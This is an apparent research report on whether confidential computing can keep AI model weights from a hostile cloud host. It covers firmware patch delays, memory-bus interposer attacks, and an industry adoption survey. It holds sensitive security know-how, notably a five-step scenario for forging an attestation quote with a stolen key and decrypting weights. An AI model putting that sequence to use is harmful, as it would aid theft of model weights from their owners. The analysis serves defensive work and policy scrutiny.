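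A host may be able to exploit a flaw before customers know about it or a fix exists. The ETH Zurich researchers reported Fabricked to AMD in August 2025, AMD released the first fix in late November, and the public learned of it in April 2026. For the first three months, checking the version could not have protected customers because no fixed version existed. Swidowski and colleagues knew about the Intel flaw for months before customers did. Google and Intel fixed it, but the case shows that cloud companies employ people who can find such flaws, and a hostile host could keep one secret.

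AMD sends fixes to server makers, which prepare updates for the host to install. Under NVIDIA's guide, the platform's operator is also responsible for firmware updates. A host can delay an update for ordinary reasons, such as testing, or because it wants to keep a flaw open. The owner of the weights can respond only by withholding the key and doing without the server.

Relying on patches therefore gives the owner continuing work:

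- Follow security bulletins from Intel, AMD and NVIDIA, and raise the minimum versions in the key-release policy after each fix.
- Refuse VMs with debugging or migration enabled, and processors such as Milan whose version reports are no longer reliable.
- Remove old VM images from the approved list. Otherwise the host could start one with a known flaw and receive the key.
- Check running servers again after each bulletin, because a check at launch says nothing about flaws discovered later.
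- Keep enough spare capacity to stop using outdated machines without shutting down the service.

The owner also has to make sure the key reaches the machine it checked. A team led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden found that an attacker can redirect some attested connections to a compromised machine, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). The team tried seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented the redirection. Encrypting the weight key with a public key authenticated by the VM's attestation report should make a redirected message useless, provided the VM's private key hasn't leaked.

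A model owner can't force a hostile host to shut down an old VM. The host could instead pause the VM, leave the firmware unpatched and keep the power on until someone publishes an exploit. The VM's memory would still contain the session keys, and the GPU would still hold the weights. No one has reported such an attack, but it would need only the hypervisor's ordinary powers and a flaw discovered later. The owner could change the weight key and block every future launch, but neither step would remove the weights from the paused machine.

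## What a host with physical access can do

A cloud host that finds no software flaw to exploit can still open the server. It can take the server out of service and spend months in a laboratory examining its memory with attached probes, whereas a dishonest technician has to work quickly in a guarded room.

The usual threat model for confidential VMs excludes physical attacks by the host. As *AMD SEV-SNP* describes it, the customer trusts the cloud company with the hardware but not with the hypervisor, although the same company typically controls both. This is reasonable for a customer who fears hackers or a rogue administrator, but it doesn't protect a model owner from the company itself, which can attack through the hardware.

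### Three attacks on server memory

In 2025, researchers published three attacks on the encrypted traffic between a server's CPU and its memory modules. Each uses an interposer.

| Attack | Memory | Cost of the device | Access needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Under €50 | Motherboard | Altered or replayed encrypted memory, breaking Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP |
| WireTap | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | Memory slot | Attestation key from Intel SGX |
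| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Memory slot, plus control of the operating system | Attestation keys for Intel SGX and TDX, and signing keys from inside an AMD confidential VM |

Battering RAM came from a team at KU Leuven that had published a related attack, BadRAM, in 2024. Intel and AMD responded to BadRAM with startup checks for memory modules that misreport their layout. The Battering RAM device behaves normally during those checks. The attacker then flips a switch, and the device redirects protected addresses to locations the attacker controls (The Hacker News, 2025).

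WireTap is an attack that observes data without altering it. According to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue built a device from second-hand electronics and used it to extract the attestation key from SGX, Intel's older TEE for protecting individual programs. SGX still matters for confidential VMs because Intel uses it to protect the small programs that sign TDX quotes.

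TEE.fail, disclosed that October by largely the same researchers, is the most relevant to GPU servers. It works on DDR5, the memory in current servers. Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) lists its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and the Xeon 6 as affected. The forum post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that the attack takes about 15 minutes. It also reports that the researchers forged a TDX quote with nonsensical measurements that still verified at "UpToDate", Intel's highest trust level, so installing every patch gives no protection.

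*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues) reports a narrower result for AMD. The attack extracted signing keys from a standard encryption library running in a confidential VM on a Zen 5 processor, but the paper doesn't report extracting AMD's own attestation key. Zen 5's Ciphertext Hiding feature stops the hypervisor from reading a VM's encrypted memory, but it doesn't stop an interposer, which reads the same ciphertext from the wires.

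The low prices that attracted most of the attention matter least for a cloud company. Lee, Jung and colleagues described a memory-bus attack in 2020 in *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*. Chuang and colleagues cite a cost of around $170,000 for that earlier kind of setup, which a hyperscaler could easily have afforded. A cheap device mainly brings the attack within reach of individual insiders. TEE.fail, however, requires control of the server's operating system as well as physical access. The company has both, but a technician who swaps memory modules may have only physical access.

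### The same data gives the same ciphertext

Both chipmakers encrypt server memory deterministically. For a block of plaintext *P* at physical address *a*, the processor computes

*C* = *E*(*K*, *a*, *P*)

where *K* is the memory encryption key. Nothing else goes into the calculation. If a program writes the same 16 bytes to the same address twice, the same ciphertext crosses the wires twice.

An observer can't decrypt the ciphertext *C*, but can recognise it when it reappears at the same address. If they know what the program wrote the first time, they know it has written the same thing again. By watching long enough, they can build a dictionary that matches ciphertexts to plaintexts for that address. Intel (2026) describes this in a technical paper on its memory protections and concludes that the encryption keeps data confidential only from an attacker who sees the ciphertext once.

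A dictionary is practical only when there are few possible plaintexts. Sixteen bytes of model weights could take far too many values, so an interposer can't easily read weights as they pass through the VM's memory. Cryptographic keys are more exposed because many programs that sign data work through the secret key a few bits at a time, using each group of bits to select an entry from a small table. With four-bit groups, the table has only 16 entries, and an observer who can recognise all 16 by their ciphertexts learns four bits of the key at each step. Chuang and colleagues recovered an Intel key from a single signing operation. Programmers had written that kind of code to take the same time whatever the key, which defeats timing attacks but doesn't stop an observer from recognising the ciphertexts.

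The encryption also doesn't record which version of a block is the latest. An attacker can save the ciphertext at an address, wait for the program to overwrite it, and put the old ciphertext back. The processor decrypts it normally, and the program continues with outdated data. The WireTap researchers, quoted in The Hacker News, say both attacks exploit deterministic encryption, WireTap to read secrets and Battering RAM to tamper with memory.

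Intel offers an optional mode that stores a 28-bit authentication tag with each 64-byte line of memory. The processor computes the tag from the ciphertext, the address and a key, but not from a version number. An old line together with its old tag would therefore still pass, although an attacker has to replay both, which is harder. Intel's paper rates its protection against physical attacks as follows:

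| Protection against physical attack | Basic mode | Mode with tags |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Partial | Partial |
| Integrity | No | Partial |
| Replay | No | No |

### From a stolen key to the weights

A cloud host could use the three teams' results to steal a model, though none of the teams did so. The theft would be possible even if the owner followed the full key-release protocol, provided the owner accepted any up-to-date Intel server with an NVIDIA GPU in CC mode.

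1. The owner's key service can't see the machine that asks for the weight key. It relies on the CPU's signed quote to confirm that the machine is a confidential VM running the approved image.
2. The host takes a spare server with the right kind of Intel processor to its laboratory and extracts the key that certifies its quotes. The servers running the model stay untouched.
3. On an ordinary computer, the host runs a program that creates its own key pair and requests the weight key. The program signs a false quote containing the measurements the owner expects, the verifier's fresh nonce and its own public key.
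4. The signature leads back to Intel through a genuine certificate, so the verifier accepts the quote.
5. The key service encrypts the weight key with the program's public key. The host decrypts it, then decrypts the copy of the weight file in its own storage.

The attack never touches the GPU that holds the weights, so the GPU's firewall and in-package memory don't stop it. The nonce and the link to a public key don't stop it either, because the host signs a new quote containing the right values. Chuang and colleagues demonstrated steps 2 to 4 against other services, and the final step is ordinary decryption. One of those services was BuilderNet, which uses TDX to keep the contents of Ethereum blocks secret while it assembles them. A malicious operator could have extracted BuilderNet's configuration secrets and traded on what it saw.

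Intel could end the attack by revoking the compromised certificate, but only if it knew of the compromise, and the host has no reason to report its own theft. The owner might notice an unexplained request in the key service's log, since an owner running 200 servers should see 200 key releases, plus one for each restart. But Google's confidential GPU machines stop whenever Google services the hardware, so the host could pass off one extra request as a restart.

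With AMD processors, the host needs a different way to get the attestation key. Shen and Qin obtained the equivalent secret from the older Milan generation using only software. On newer chips, the host could instead attack the genuine VM while it receives the weight key, and try to extract the private key needed to decrypt the weight key. No one has demonstrated this against a model server, but Chuang and colleagues used a similar attack against Secret, a blockchain network whose machines share a master key inside SGX. They extracted one machine's private key from protected memory and used it to obtain the master key, without forging any attestation. The same approach would also work on Intel machines even if their attestation keys were safe.

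### Borrowing a GPU's report

The false machine in step 3 can pass even if the owner also requires a GPU report. Chuang and colleagues got past this check without breaking any NVIDIA key, by presenting a genuine report from a GPU in a different computer as their own. Two applications, one hosting programming notebooks and the other a front end for a language model, then passed NVIDIA's attestation while running with no TEE. Both used dstack, Phala's software for running containers in TDX.

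The borrowed report worked because it showed that a genuine GPU somewhere was in CC mode but didn't tie that GPU to a particular confidential VM. In an uncompromised system, the VM's measured software links the GPU to the VM. If the host has forged the CPU's quote, the owner no longer knows what software requested the GPU's report.

Since then, the chipmakers have worked mainly on expressing and enforcing the connection. In July 2026, Kostal, Xia, Yu and others at Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA revised their draft format for combined CPU and GPU results on Azure. Under the draft, an owner should release secrets only if all the components are bound together. An optional field records whether this binding can be proven, and its permitted values include "unknown". The draft also assumes that GPUs don't share confidential data over NVLink, which excludes the large models that most need protection.

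NVIDIA plans to base its trusted device path on TDISP, which would make the connection in hardware. Nertney and Mandakolathur say its link encryption is meant to resist physical attacks. Intel has published specifications for its side, Intel TDX Connect, as part of TDX 2.0, but operators' standard software still lacked TDISP in May 2026.

Binding the reports would stop an attacker who has to borrow someone else's GPU, but probably not a cloud company with a stolen CPU key. The company owns thousands of genuine GPUs, so it could connect one to its unprotected program and get a GPU report that correctly identifies the connection, even though the CPU's quote would still contain the false claim.

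### Are physical attacks out of scope?

Intel's announcement says that the company still considers interposer attacks to be outside what SGX and TDX protect against. AMD plans no mitigations for the same reason, according to its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). Neither company has fixed the problem on existing processors, and Intel has indicated to the researchers that a microcode update can't change the memory encryption engine.

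The chipmakers have a fair defence. Years before TEE.fail, they had documented that their threat models excluded physical attacks, and they designed server TEEs for guarded data centres. *AMD SEV-SNP* argues that the recent attacks confirm that this exclusion is right. NVIDIA is in a weaker position because it promised in an August 2025 white paper that an interposer on main memory would reveal nothing. Two months later, TEE.fail contradicted that on both Intel and AMD servers.

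Chuang and colleagues answer that many customers use TEEs so that they don't have to trust the operator, a purpose the threat model doesn't cover because the hardware relies on the operator for physical security. Public descriptions of TEEs encourage this use. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier on Security, 2025) explains that TEEs separate the company that runs a chip from the one that secures it, and can keep a cloud provider from seeing what its customers compute. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (Goodin, 2025) describes assurances that hold even after an attacker has taken over the whole operating system. Those assurances concern software, but a customer could easily read them as covering the cloud company as a whole.

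The researchers say users "must ensure they trust their cloud". A hospital can follow this advice and still benefit from protection against hackers and other tenants. But a model owner who wants to keep weights from the cloud company can't follow it, because that company is the adversary.

### Guards, audits and lists of known machines

Most proposed remedies are meant to show that a machine is somewhere nobody will attack it, so how much they help depends on who vouches for the location.

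| Remedy | What it can stop | What the owner still trusts the host to do |
|---|---|---|
| Guards and audits | Lone insiders and intruders | Enforce the rules on its own engineers |
| List of machines signed by the host | False quotes from machines outside the cloud | Keep the list honest and leave listed machines unopened |
| List of machines compiled by the owner | False quotes from any unlisted machine, including the host's laboratory | Leave listed machines unopened |
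| Proof of location signed by the host | Workloads secretly moved elsewhere | Sign honestly and leave the machines unopened |
| Bound CPU and GPU reports | GPU reports borrowed from another system | Refrain from stealing a CPU key |
| Randomised memory encryption with replay checks | Interposers on memory modules | Nothing, as far as the memory bus is concerned |

Guards, cameras and locked cages make it hard for one technician to fit an interposer unseen. But if the model's owner accepts any genuine Intel server, the host could attack a spare one in a laboratory, however well the servers running the model are guarded. An independent auditor can't easily rule this out either, and sees the building only on the day of the visit. The owner could post its own guards around a rented cage, which would reduce its dependence on the host more than any certificate does, but the guards would have to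 watch the servers continuously, including during repairs.

Accepting only machines on a known list prevents an attacker from using a key extracted from some other machine in a laboratory. Every server CPU has a unique identifier, and the chipmaker's certificate ties the machine's attestation key to it. A quote signed with a stolen key therefore still carries the identifier of the machine the key was stolen from. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) proposes that the organisation managing a set of servers sign a certificate for each identifier, which the verifier compares with the identifier in the CPU's evidence. In tests, the extra check took about 5 milliseconds. It requires no new hardware, and the organisation can revoke a machine without waiting for the chipmaker.

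AMD and Intel each have a way to link a server to a named company. AMD can issue a cloud company a signing key for its SEV-SNP servers, with a certificate that names the company. Intel's newer scheme, Platform Ownership Endorsements, uses a signed statement that a particular machine belongs to a named owner. In *Platform Ownership Endorsements*, Intel moderator Benny_Intel announced a first tool for extracting the machine identifiers. The scheme is Intel's most direct response to these attacks so far, but it doesn't make memory any harder to read.

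*A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) points out that an endorsement is only as trustworthy as whoever signed it, and that the signer may be the cloud provider. A hostile provider could endorse its own laboratory machine. The profile has no way to revoke an individual endorsement, and Intel's tool makes each one valid for five years unless the signer chooses a shorter period.

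A cautious owner would make its own list of servers, recording each CPU's identifier during installation and refusing keys to every other machine. The host could still have extracted a server's key before the owner arrived. Sakurai suggests resetting the platform's identity at deployment to discard information that someone could later use for forgery. After that, security depends on nobody opening a listed server. Sakurai's threat model excludes attackers with physical access to the organisation's own machines, but a cloud company has that access.

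### Proof of location

*Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes adding a machine's location to the attestation evidence. Its protocol, Data Center Execution Assurance, combines the confidential VM's report with one from a TPM whose certificate the cloud company issues. If the two match, the verifier can conclude that the VM is running on the cloud company's hardware and not on a server in an attacker's home.

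*Mind the Gap*, a blog post from Flashbots, the Ethereum research company that helped design the protocol, describes two roots of trust, the chipmaker and the data-centre operator. This is a large improvement for a blockchain network that lets anyone contribute a server, because the attacker is usually the person with the server at home. But the data-centre operator is the party a model owner wants to exclude, and the protocol would confirm that the weights are in that operator's building, where the operator can reach them.

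Using a TPM also adds a component to defend. Sakurai notes that earlier attacks recovered keys from TPMs without physical access. Sakurai also cites delays of about 300 milliseconds for a virtual TPM and 550 milliseconds for a separate TPM chip. These delays hardly matter for a server that loads its weights once and runs for weeks.

The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a separate project, relies less on the cloud company's own statements. Several independent organisations keep a public register of CPU identifiers and locations, and a majority must approve each addition. Their methods include sending members to witness a machine in person and attaching tamper-evident radio tags. A cloud company would have to deceive the witnesses or defeat the tags instead of only signing a false statement, though it would still have physical access to the machine after the witnesses left.

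### Stronger memory encryption

Only a change to the memory encryption would remove the need to trust whoever has physical access to the server. The processor would have to mix a changing value into each encryption, so that writing the same data twice gave different ciphertexts. It would also have to check on each read that it had received the latest version of the data.

Intel's version of SGX for personal computers varied the encryption with every write, but it protected at most 512 megabytes. Intel dropped this feature when it extended SGX to servers with up to a terabyte of protected memory. It has also discontinued the consumer version, partly because it was slow.

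The overhead of replay protection grows with memory size. A terabyte contains about 16 billion 64-byte lines. Without compression, an eight-byte version counter for each line would take up 125 gigabytes, an eighth of the memory. That is too much to fit on the chip, so the processor would have to store most of the counters in the same exposed memory and protect them against replay as well. Every read could then require extra reads to check the counters.

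Software can help a little in the meantime. Intel recommends adding random data to sensitive values, and changing that data on every write protects them better than adding it once. This uses more memory and requires rewriting the code that handles secrets. A model owner could do this for the program that receives the weight key, but not for Intel's own signing software, from which the researchers took the attestation key.

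Sakurai considers waiting for a hardware fix unrealistic as of 2026, and Chuang and colleagues expect these attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future. A fix would protect only new processors, so the owner would have to refuse keys to all older ones. Otherwise, a host could forge a quote using a single vulnerable server that remained on the approved list.

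## How far frontier developers have adopted it

As of early December 2026, no frontier developer had publicly confirmed using confidential computing to protect the weights of its leading models from a hyperscaler that hosts them. Several companies run confidential AI services, but mostly to hide users' prompts. Vendors that advertise protection for weights usually mean protection from customers who run the model on their own servers.

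Developers have good reasons to keep quiet about their defences, so silence doesn't prove that they aren't using the technology. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, for example, leaves some details out of its public version to avoid telling attackers too much about current protections. The grades below therefore describe only the public record. "Deployed" means a company says the service is running. "Announced" means it has named a product or partner without showing a service in use. "Researched" means it has published a design, and "not disclosed" means it hasn't said whether it uses the technology.

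### From OpenAI's call to Anthropic's design

OpenAI called for confidential GPUs in May 2024, in a post titled *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI*. It wanted GPUs that could prove they were genuine, and weights that stayed encrypted until they reached the GPU. Each GPU would have its own cryptographic identity, so a developer could encrypt a model for a specific GPU or group of GPUs. OpenAI hasn't said whether it now serves its own models this way. It runs part of ChatGPT on Google's A4X Max machines, which gained confidential-computing support in October 2026, but neither company has said that OpenAI uses it.

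In June 2025, Pattern Labs and Anthropic published a much fuller design in their whitepaper *Confidential Inference Systems*. They call it a reference design and don't describe a system that Anthropic runs. The existing projects they cite are an Amazon code sample and the Stanford chat demonstration on an H100. Pattern Labs, now called Irregular, presented the paper as research towards a future in which developers can deploy powerful models with cryptographic guarantees. Anthropic's public record therefore counts as "researched".

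In the design, a program inside the TEE decrypts the weights and answers requests. The host runs a second program outside the TEE, which starts the first one and carries its messages. The program in the TEE has no other outside connection. Because it contains nothing specific to one model, it can serve many models and should rarely need to change, which makes it practical for the model owner and the host to inspect. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that the model owner and the host share ownership of the source code or publish it. If they can't reproduce the build exactly, they can use software that compares the compiled program with its source.

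The paper covers two ways of getting weights into an accelerator that has its own TEE. In one, only the accelerator can obtain the weight key, and the CPU passes along ciphertext that it can't read. In the other, a TEE on the CPU decrypts the weights and encrypts them again for the accelerator. NVIDIA's CC mode works the second way. The first way would remove the confidential VM, the weaker half of today's systems, from the path of the weights. The first is also closer to what OpenAI asked for in 2024.

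For the most dangerous models, the paper suggests hiding the weights even from the developer's own staff. The developer could train the model inside a TEE, or harden the training servers and destroy the unencrypted copy as soon as the encrypted one is ready. This goes well beyond protection from a cloud host, and the paper does not work out the details of confidential training.

The design also treats all the accelerators as a single device and leaves out the connections between them. A developer whose model fills eight or more GPUs would have to work out that part itself. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also repeat RAND's conditions for models at its two highest security levels, SL4 and SL5, which are meant to withstand state-backed thieves. The TEE must resist physical attack, which TEEs in current server processors don't, and someone must audit and sign all the code inside it. At SL5, the developer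 should also employ experts to look for unknown flaws in the confidential-computing system.

### Does Anthropic's security standard cover its hosts?

Five months after the whitepaper, Anthropic announced that Microsoft would also host Claude, and a dispute began over what Anthropic had promised. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The policy's AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard set out how well the company would protect model weights. According to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Claude Opus 4 was the first model Anthropic deployed under that standard.

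The standard promised strong protection against most attackers, including "corporate espionage teams". It excluded "sophisticated insiders", which it defined as insiders who have, or can request, access to systems that process weights. The definition didn't say whether an insider has to work for Anthropic. Until Anthropic widened this exclusion on 14 May 2025, the standard had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working under a state's control.

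Habryka started the dispute with a LessWrong post, *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*. He argued that an espionage team at Amazon, Google or Microsoft could take Claude's weights, which would put Anthropic in breach of its policy. He inferred from the number of cloud regions offering Claude that the weights must be in those companies' ordinary data centres, without the extra precautions of a high-security government cloud.

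Habryka also cited the whitepaper. Most of what it recommends isn't standard practice in data centres, and he took its publication as a sign that Anthropic's hosts don't fully comply. His guess is reasonable, but the whitepaper is weak evidence for it because a design paper wouldn't necessarily include what its authors have negotiated privately with a host.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections to all its deployments without exception, including those in the cloud. He said he couldn't discuss specific partnerships. Habryka asked whether this meant that no host could extract the weights, even with an executive's support. Clinton answered that the May change, which excluded sophisticated insiders, addressed this concern.

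Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, agreed that the threat was out of scope. He thought it natural to count anyone with authorised access as an insider, whoever employs them. He found a US government page that appeared to support this, but acknowledged that his reading might be unusual. He also said his main worry about models at that level was terrorists acting alone or in small groups, so blocking most opportunistic thieves was enough.

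Habryka objected that this reading would count some 2,000 to 3,000 people as insiders, when he and others had expected 50 to 100. It would also let Anthropic send its weights to a competitor's executives without breaking the policy. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at the partner companies had authorised access to weights.

Karnofsky then conceded that he had taken "sophisticated insiders" to mean people authorised to access the weights themselves, although the policy refers to access to the systems that process them. On his reading, a host's technicians who can reach the machines but aren't authorised to access the weights are still in scope. He believed that Anthropic was well protected against them, but didn't know all the details of how it had vetted its partners.

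Neither side has given evidence on whether those technicians could extract Claude's weights. One participant in a related discussion said they understood that the weights already ran in a locked-down TEE that received keys only as needed, but gave no source. Nothing Anthropic has published confirms this.

In 2026 Karnofsky wrote that the ASL-3 standard had in practice led Anthropic to concentrate on a few measures, especially limits on outgoing bandwidth. Because weights are so large, these limits give Anthropic time to notice a theft. Sending out a terabyte at one megabyte per second would take more than 11 days. But the limits do little against the cloud host, which can copy a memory module's contents or an encrypted file inside its own building without sending anything over a connection that Anthropic monitors.

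### What the current policy says

Anthropic's rewritten *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. The policy includes security roughly equal to RAND's SL4 only as an industry recommendation, for models that could replace scarce weapons experts or automate AI research. Anthropic says it can't commit to the industry recommendations unilaterally.

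RAND strongly recommends confidential computing at SL4. Anthropic's policy therefore gives the company a reason to adopt confidential computing but does not commit it to doing so.

The table of these plans and recommendations doesn't mention corporate espionage teams or cloud companies' staff. It does recommend controls on insiders at the most capable developers, described as employees and contractors, up to the chief executive. Karnofsky had said he would push for clearer wording in the next version. The new text avoids the old contradiction, but the table still doesn't show whether Anthropic is trying to keep its weights from a hostile cloud host.

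Under one of the recommendations, companies in a credible industry-wide safety regime "would not need to be treated as threats to each other's model weights". Amazon, Google and Microsoft host Claude and also develop their own models, so if such a regime covered them, the recommendation wouldn't require Anthropic to protect its weights from them. Anthropic makes this exception only for a regime that can be trusted to enforce the rules, so it doesn't justify trusting the three companies today.

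The policy also calls for ambitious and possibly unconventional research projects on resisting the world's best-resourced attackers. Anthropic had begun work on two "moonshot" projects by April 2026. Karnofsky said in 2026 that he had come to appreciate how hard it is to protect weights from the strongest attackers.

### Services that run on NVIDIA's confidential GPUs

Cohere has the best-documented confidential GPU service of any language-model developer. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) reports that the company launched a confidential version of its dedicated hosting service on 16 September 2026, at no extra charge. The service combines an Intel or AMD confidential VM with an NVIDIA GPU in CC mode. The customer's computer encrypts each request with a key generated inside the TEE, so neither Cohere nor the cloud host can read it in transit.

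Customers receive an attestation report with every answer, but Kerner found it unclear whether the service verifies the machine for each request or only when the machine starts. Cohere describes its container images as open source, while Kerner reports that Cohere plans to publish the full serving software but hasn't yet. Cohere acknowledges that customers can't audit some of the firmware and virtual devices from the hardware vendors and the cloud provider, because these are closed source.

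Cohere's promise covers prompts and answers. The company doesn't say that the service keeps its weights from the cloud host, or describe who holds any key to the weights and when it is released. The host can't read inside the TEE, so the weights should be hidden from its software while the model runs. But if the weights arrive unencrypted, or are encrypted with a key from the host's own key service, the host can copy them before they enter the TEE. Cohere has publicly released the weights of several of its models, which may make secrecy less urgent for it than for Anthropic or OpenAI.

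Sina reports that Cohere also plans to add Confidential Bare Metal to Model Vault. This option gives the developer control of a dedicated server, which suits protecting weights from the host. It fits less obviously with Cohere's existing promise to customers, because Cohere would run the machine. To keep prompts private from its own staff, Cohere would need a further barrier between them and the software that handles requests.

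Apple's Private Cloud Compute is a much larger service aimed at the same problem. Apple introduced it in 2024 to run AI requests that are too demanding for a phone. It ran on servers with Apple's own chips and was designed so that Apple's staff couldn't read the requests. At its 2026 developer conference, WWDC, Apple announced that the service would expand to NVIDIA hardware in Google's cloud, so Apple now has to keep out an outside host as well as its own staff. NVIDIA says its GPUs will run part of Apple Intelligence.

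NVIDIA's announcement is about users' privacy and does not indicate whether the weights are also hidden from Google. Hiding them may matter less than usual here, because Google already knows a good deal about Apple's next models, which the two companies said in January 2026 would be based on Google's Gemini.

SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models, is a clearer example of a developer protecting its weights. NVIDIA says that Dell and SpaceXAI use confidential computing on Blackwell GPUs to protect proprietary weights and business data on customers' premises. NVIDIA doesn't name a customer or describe how keys are released, so this counts only as an announced use. The host here is the business that bought the Dell servers, such as a bank or manufacturer. It has the same physical access as a cloud company but is probably less able to attack a memory bus.

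IT-Online reports that Google's Gemini will run on Blackwell servers in customers' own data centres, and that confidential computing will protect the models as well as users' prompts and the data customers use for fine-tuning. Google, as the model owner, will have to trust hardware in someone else's building, as Anthropic does when Google hosts Claude.

NVIDIA also lists the speech-recognition company Deepgram, which works with the security company Fortanix to keep its weights and customers' audio encrypted on regulated customers' premises. These three on-premises cases show that developers consider weight protection worth paying for when they distrust the host, but none is evidence that a frontier developer hides its weights from a hyperscaler.

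### Services that run in the developer's own cloud

Three of the largest developers use TEEs in their own data centres to keep themselves from seeing users' prompts. Meta's Private Processing, announced in 2025, runs AI features for WhatsApp in confidential VMs with NVIDIA GPUs in CC mode, so that Meta can't read the messages being summarised. Google launched Private AI Compute in November 2025 for Gemini features on phones, using its own TPUs. In 2024, Microsoft opened a preview of confidential transcription with OpenAI's speech model Whisper on Azure's H100 machines.

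In all three, the company that runs the model also owns the servers. Google and Meta have no outside host to protect their weights from in these services, and OpenAI had already published Whisper's weights. The services are still evidence that confidential accelerators can handle real products, but summarising messages or transcribing speech takes much smaller models than the ones frontier developers most want to protect.

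| Developer and service | Grade | Weights hidden from the host? | Prompts hidden from the operator? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude on three clouds | Researched; use in production not disclosed | Included in the design | Included in the design |
| OpenAI, ChatGPT | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Google, Gemini on customers' servers | Announced | Yes, from the customer | Yes |
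| Google, Private AI Compute | Deployed | Google is the host | Yes |
| Microsoft, Whisper on Azure | Deployed as a preview | Weights already public | Yes |
| Meta, Private Processing | Deployed | Meta is the host | Yes |
| SpaceXAI, models on Dell servers | Announced | Yes, from the customer | Protects business data; operator not specified |
| Apple, Private Cloud Compute on NVIDIA GPUs | Announced | Not stated | Yes |
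| Cohere, Model Vault | Deployed | Not promised, but likely while the model runs | Yes |

### Claude also runs on TPUs and Trainium

CC mode exists only on NVIDIA's GPUs, but Anthropic also runs Claude on Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium AI chips. Turning on CC mode for Claude's NVIDIA servers would leave the copies of the weights on those other chips as exposed as before, and a thief needs only one copy. It would therefore do little to protect the weights from Amazon or Google until their own chips had comparable protection.

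Pattern Labs and Anthropic include a method for accelerators that have no TEE of their own, which is to attach the accelerator to a TEE on the CPU. They describe two versions:

- The hardware lets only the TEE use the accelerator. For example, it can reserve certain CPU cores for that purpose and set up memory that one side can only write to and the other can only read.
- The whole VM, including the accelerator, counts as the TEE. This needs no special handling, but a flaw in the operating system or any service running on it could then expose the weights.

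They warn that neither version fully protects the weights, because the weights travel from the CPU to the accelerator unencrypted and a technician with a bus analyser could record them. The accelerator also has to isolate its own memory and turn off its debugging functions, as NVIDIA's does in CC mode.

Amazon's approach resembles the second version. Nitro isolates each customer's whole machine from Amazon's staff. In April 2024, Amazon said it planned to offer an encrypted path from its isolated environments into machines with Trainium2 and Blackwell chips. That would close the gap described in the whitepaper, but Amazon would still have designed the chip, the server and the system used to verify both.

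Google has the same problem with TPUs in its own cloud. Private AI Compute is evidence that Google can separate TPU workloads from its staff, and the TPU 8tx adds hardware protection, but the company would still be vouching for its own accelerator.

A developer that wanted consistent protection could serve its models only on NVIDIA hardware. Anthropic would have to give up a large part of its computing capacity to do this, at a time when demand for AI chips far exceeds supply, so it is unlikely to make the change for this protection alone.

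### Hosts with a stake in the model

The largest hosts are often investors in the developers they serve. Microsoft is a major shareholder in OpenAI, and their October 2025 agreement gives it rights to OpenAI's models, including the weights, through 2032. Technical measures to keep those weights from Microsoft as a company would achieve little, since it already has rights to them. The measures may still be worth using because they could stop a rogue Microsoft employee or a hacker.

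Amazon and Google have each invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, and Microsoft and NVIDIA agreed to invest when Microsoft became a host. These investments give them no right to Claude's weights. An investor has a reason not to steal them, since the scandal would damage its investment. But Amazon, Google and Microsoft also train competing models, and a large enough lead in AI could be worth more to one of them than its shares in Anthropic.

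A developer that depends on a few companies for both investment and computing power is in a weak position to insist on its own firmware or guards in their data centres. This is a plausible reason for slow adoption, but it is an inference because the terms of these deals are mostly secret.

### Contracts, customers and debugging

For now, developers seem to rely mainly on contracts and the host's own controls. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that Amazon's promise of no operator access is part of Nitro's service terms. They add that such a promise is hard for outsiders to verify, and cite NCC Group's review as a partial answer. At Anthropic, the officer responsible for the scaling policy reviews major contracts, including deployment partnerships, for compliance with that policy.

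A contract with a company as rich as Amazon deters theft because the developer could sue for enormous damages. It works badly if the theft goes unnoticed or a government compels the host to cooperate, and a court can't make a stolen copy of the weights disappear. VentureBeat's description of rack-scale confidential computing as a way for customers to replace contractual trust in cloud providers with cryptographic proof is too optimistic if the host is willing to attack the hardware. Because a developer that adopts the technology would still need a contract forbidding physical attacks, it is easier to put off the technical work.

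Customers also push developers to protect prompts before weights. Kerner links Cohere's launch to reports that NVIDIA, Palantir and Booz Allen had restricted their use of Anthropic's models after Anthropic changed its data-retention policy. A developer that can prove it doesn't see customers' data may win over companies with such concerns. Customers don't benefit directly when a developer hides its weights from a cloud host such as Amazon, so the developer has to accept the slower performance and do the engineering work itself.

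Debugging is harder in a TEE because the features that keep out the host also keep out the developer's engineers. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list breakpoints, traces and performance counters among the functions a TEE disables. They also warn that if a developer lets a TEE decrypt the weights in debug mode, the weights can probably be decrypted outside a TEE too. Engineers therefore can't simply switch on debug mode when a production server fails. They can use NVIDIA's developer mode on a test machine, but a fault that appears only under heavy traffic may be hard to reproduce there.

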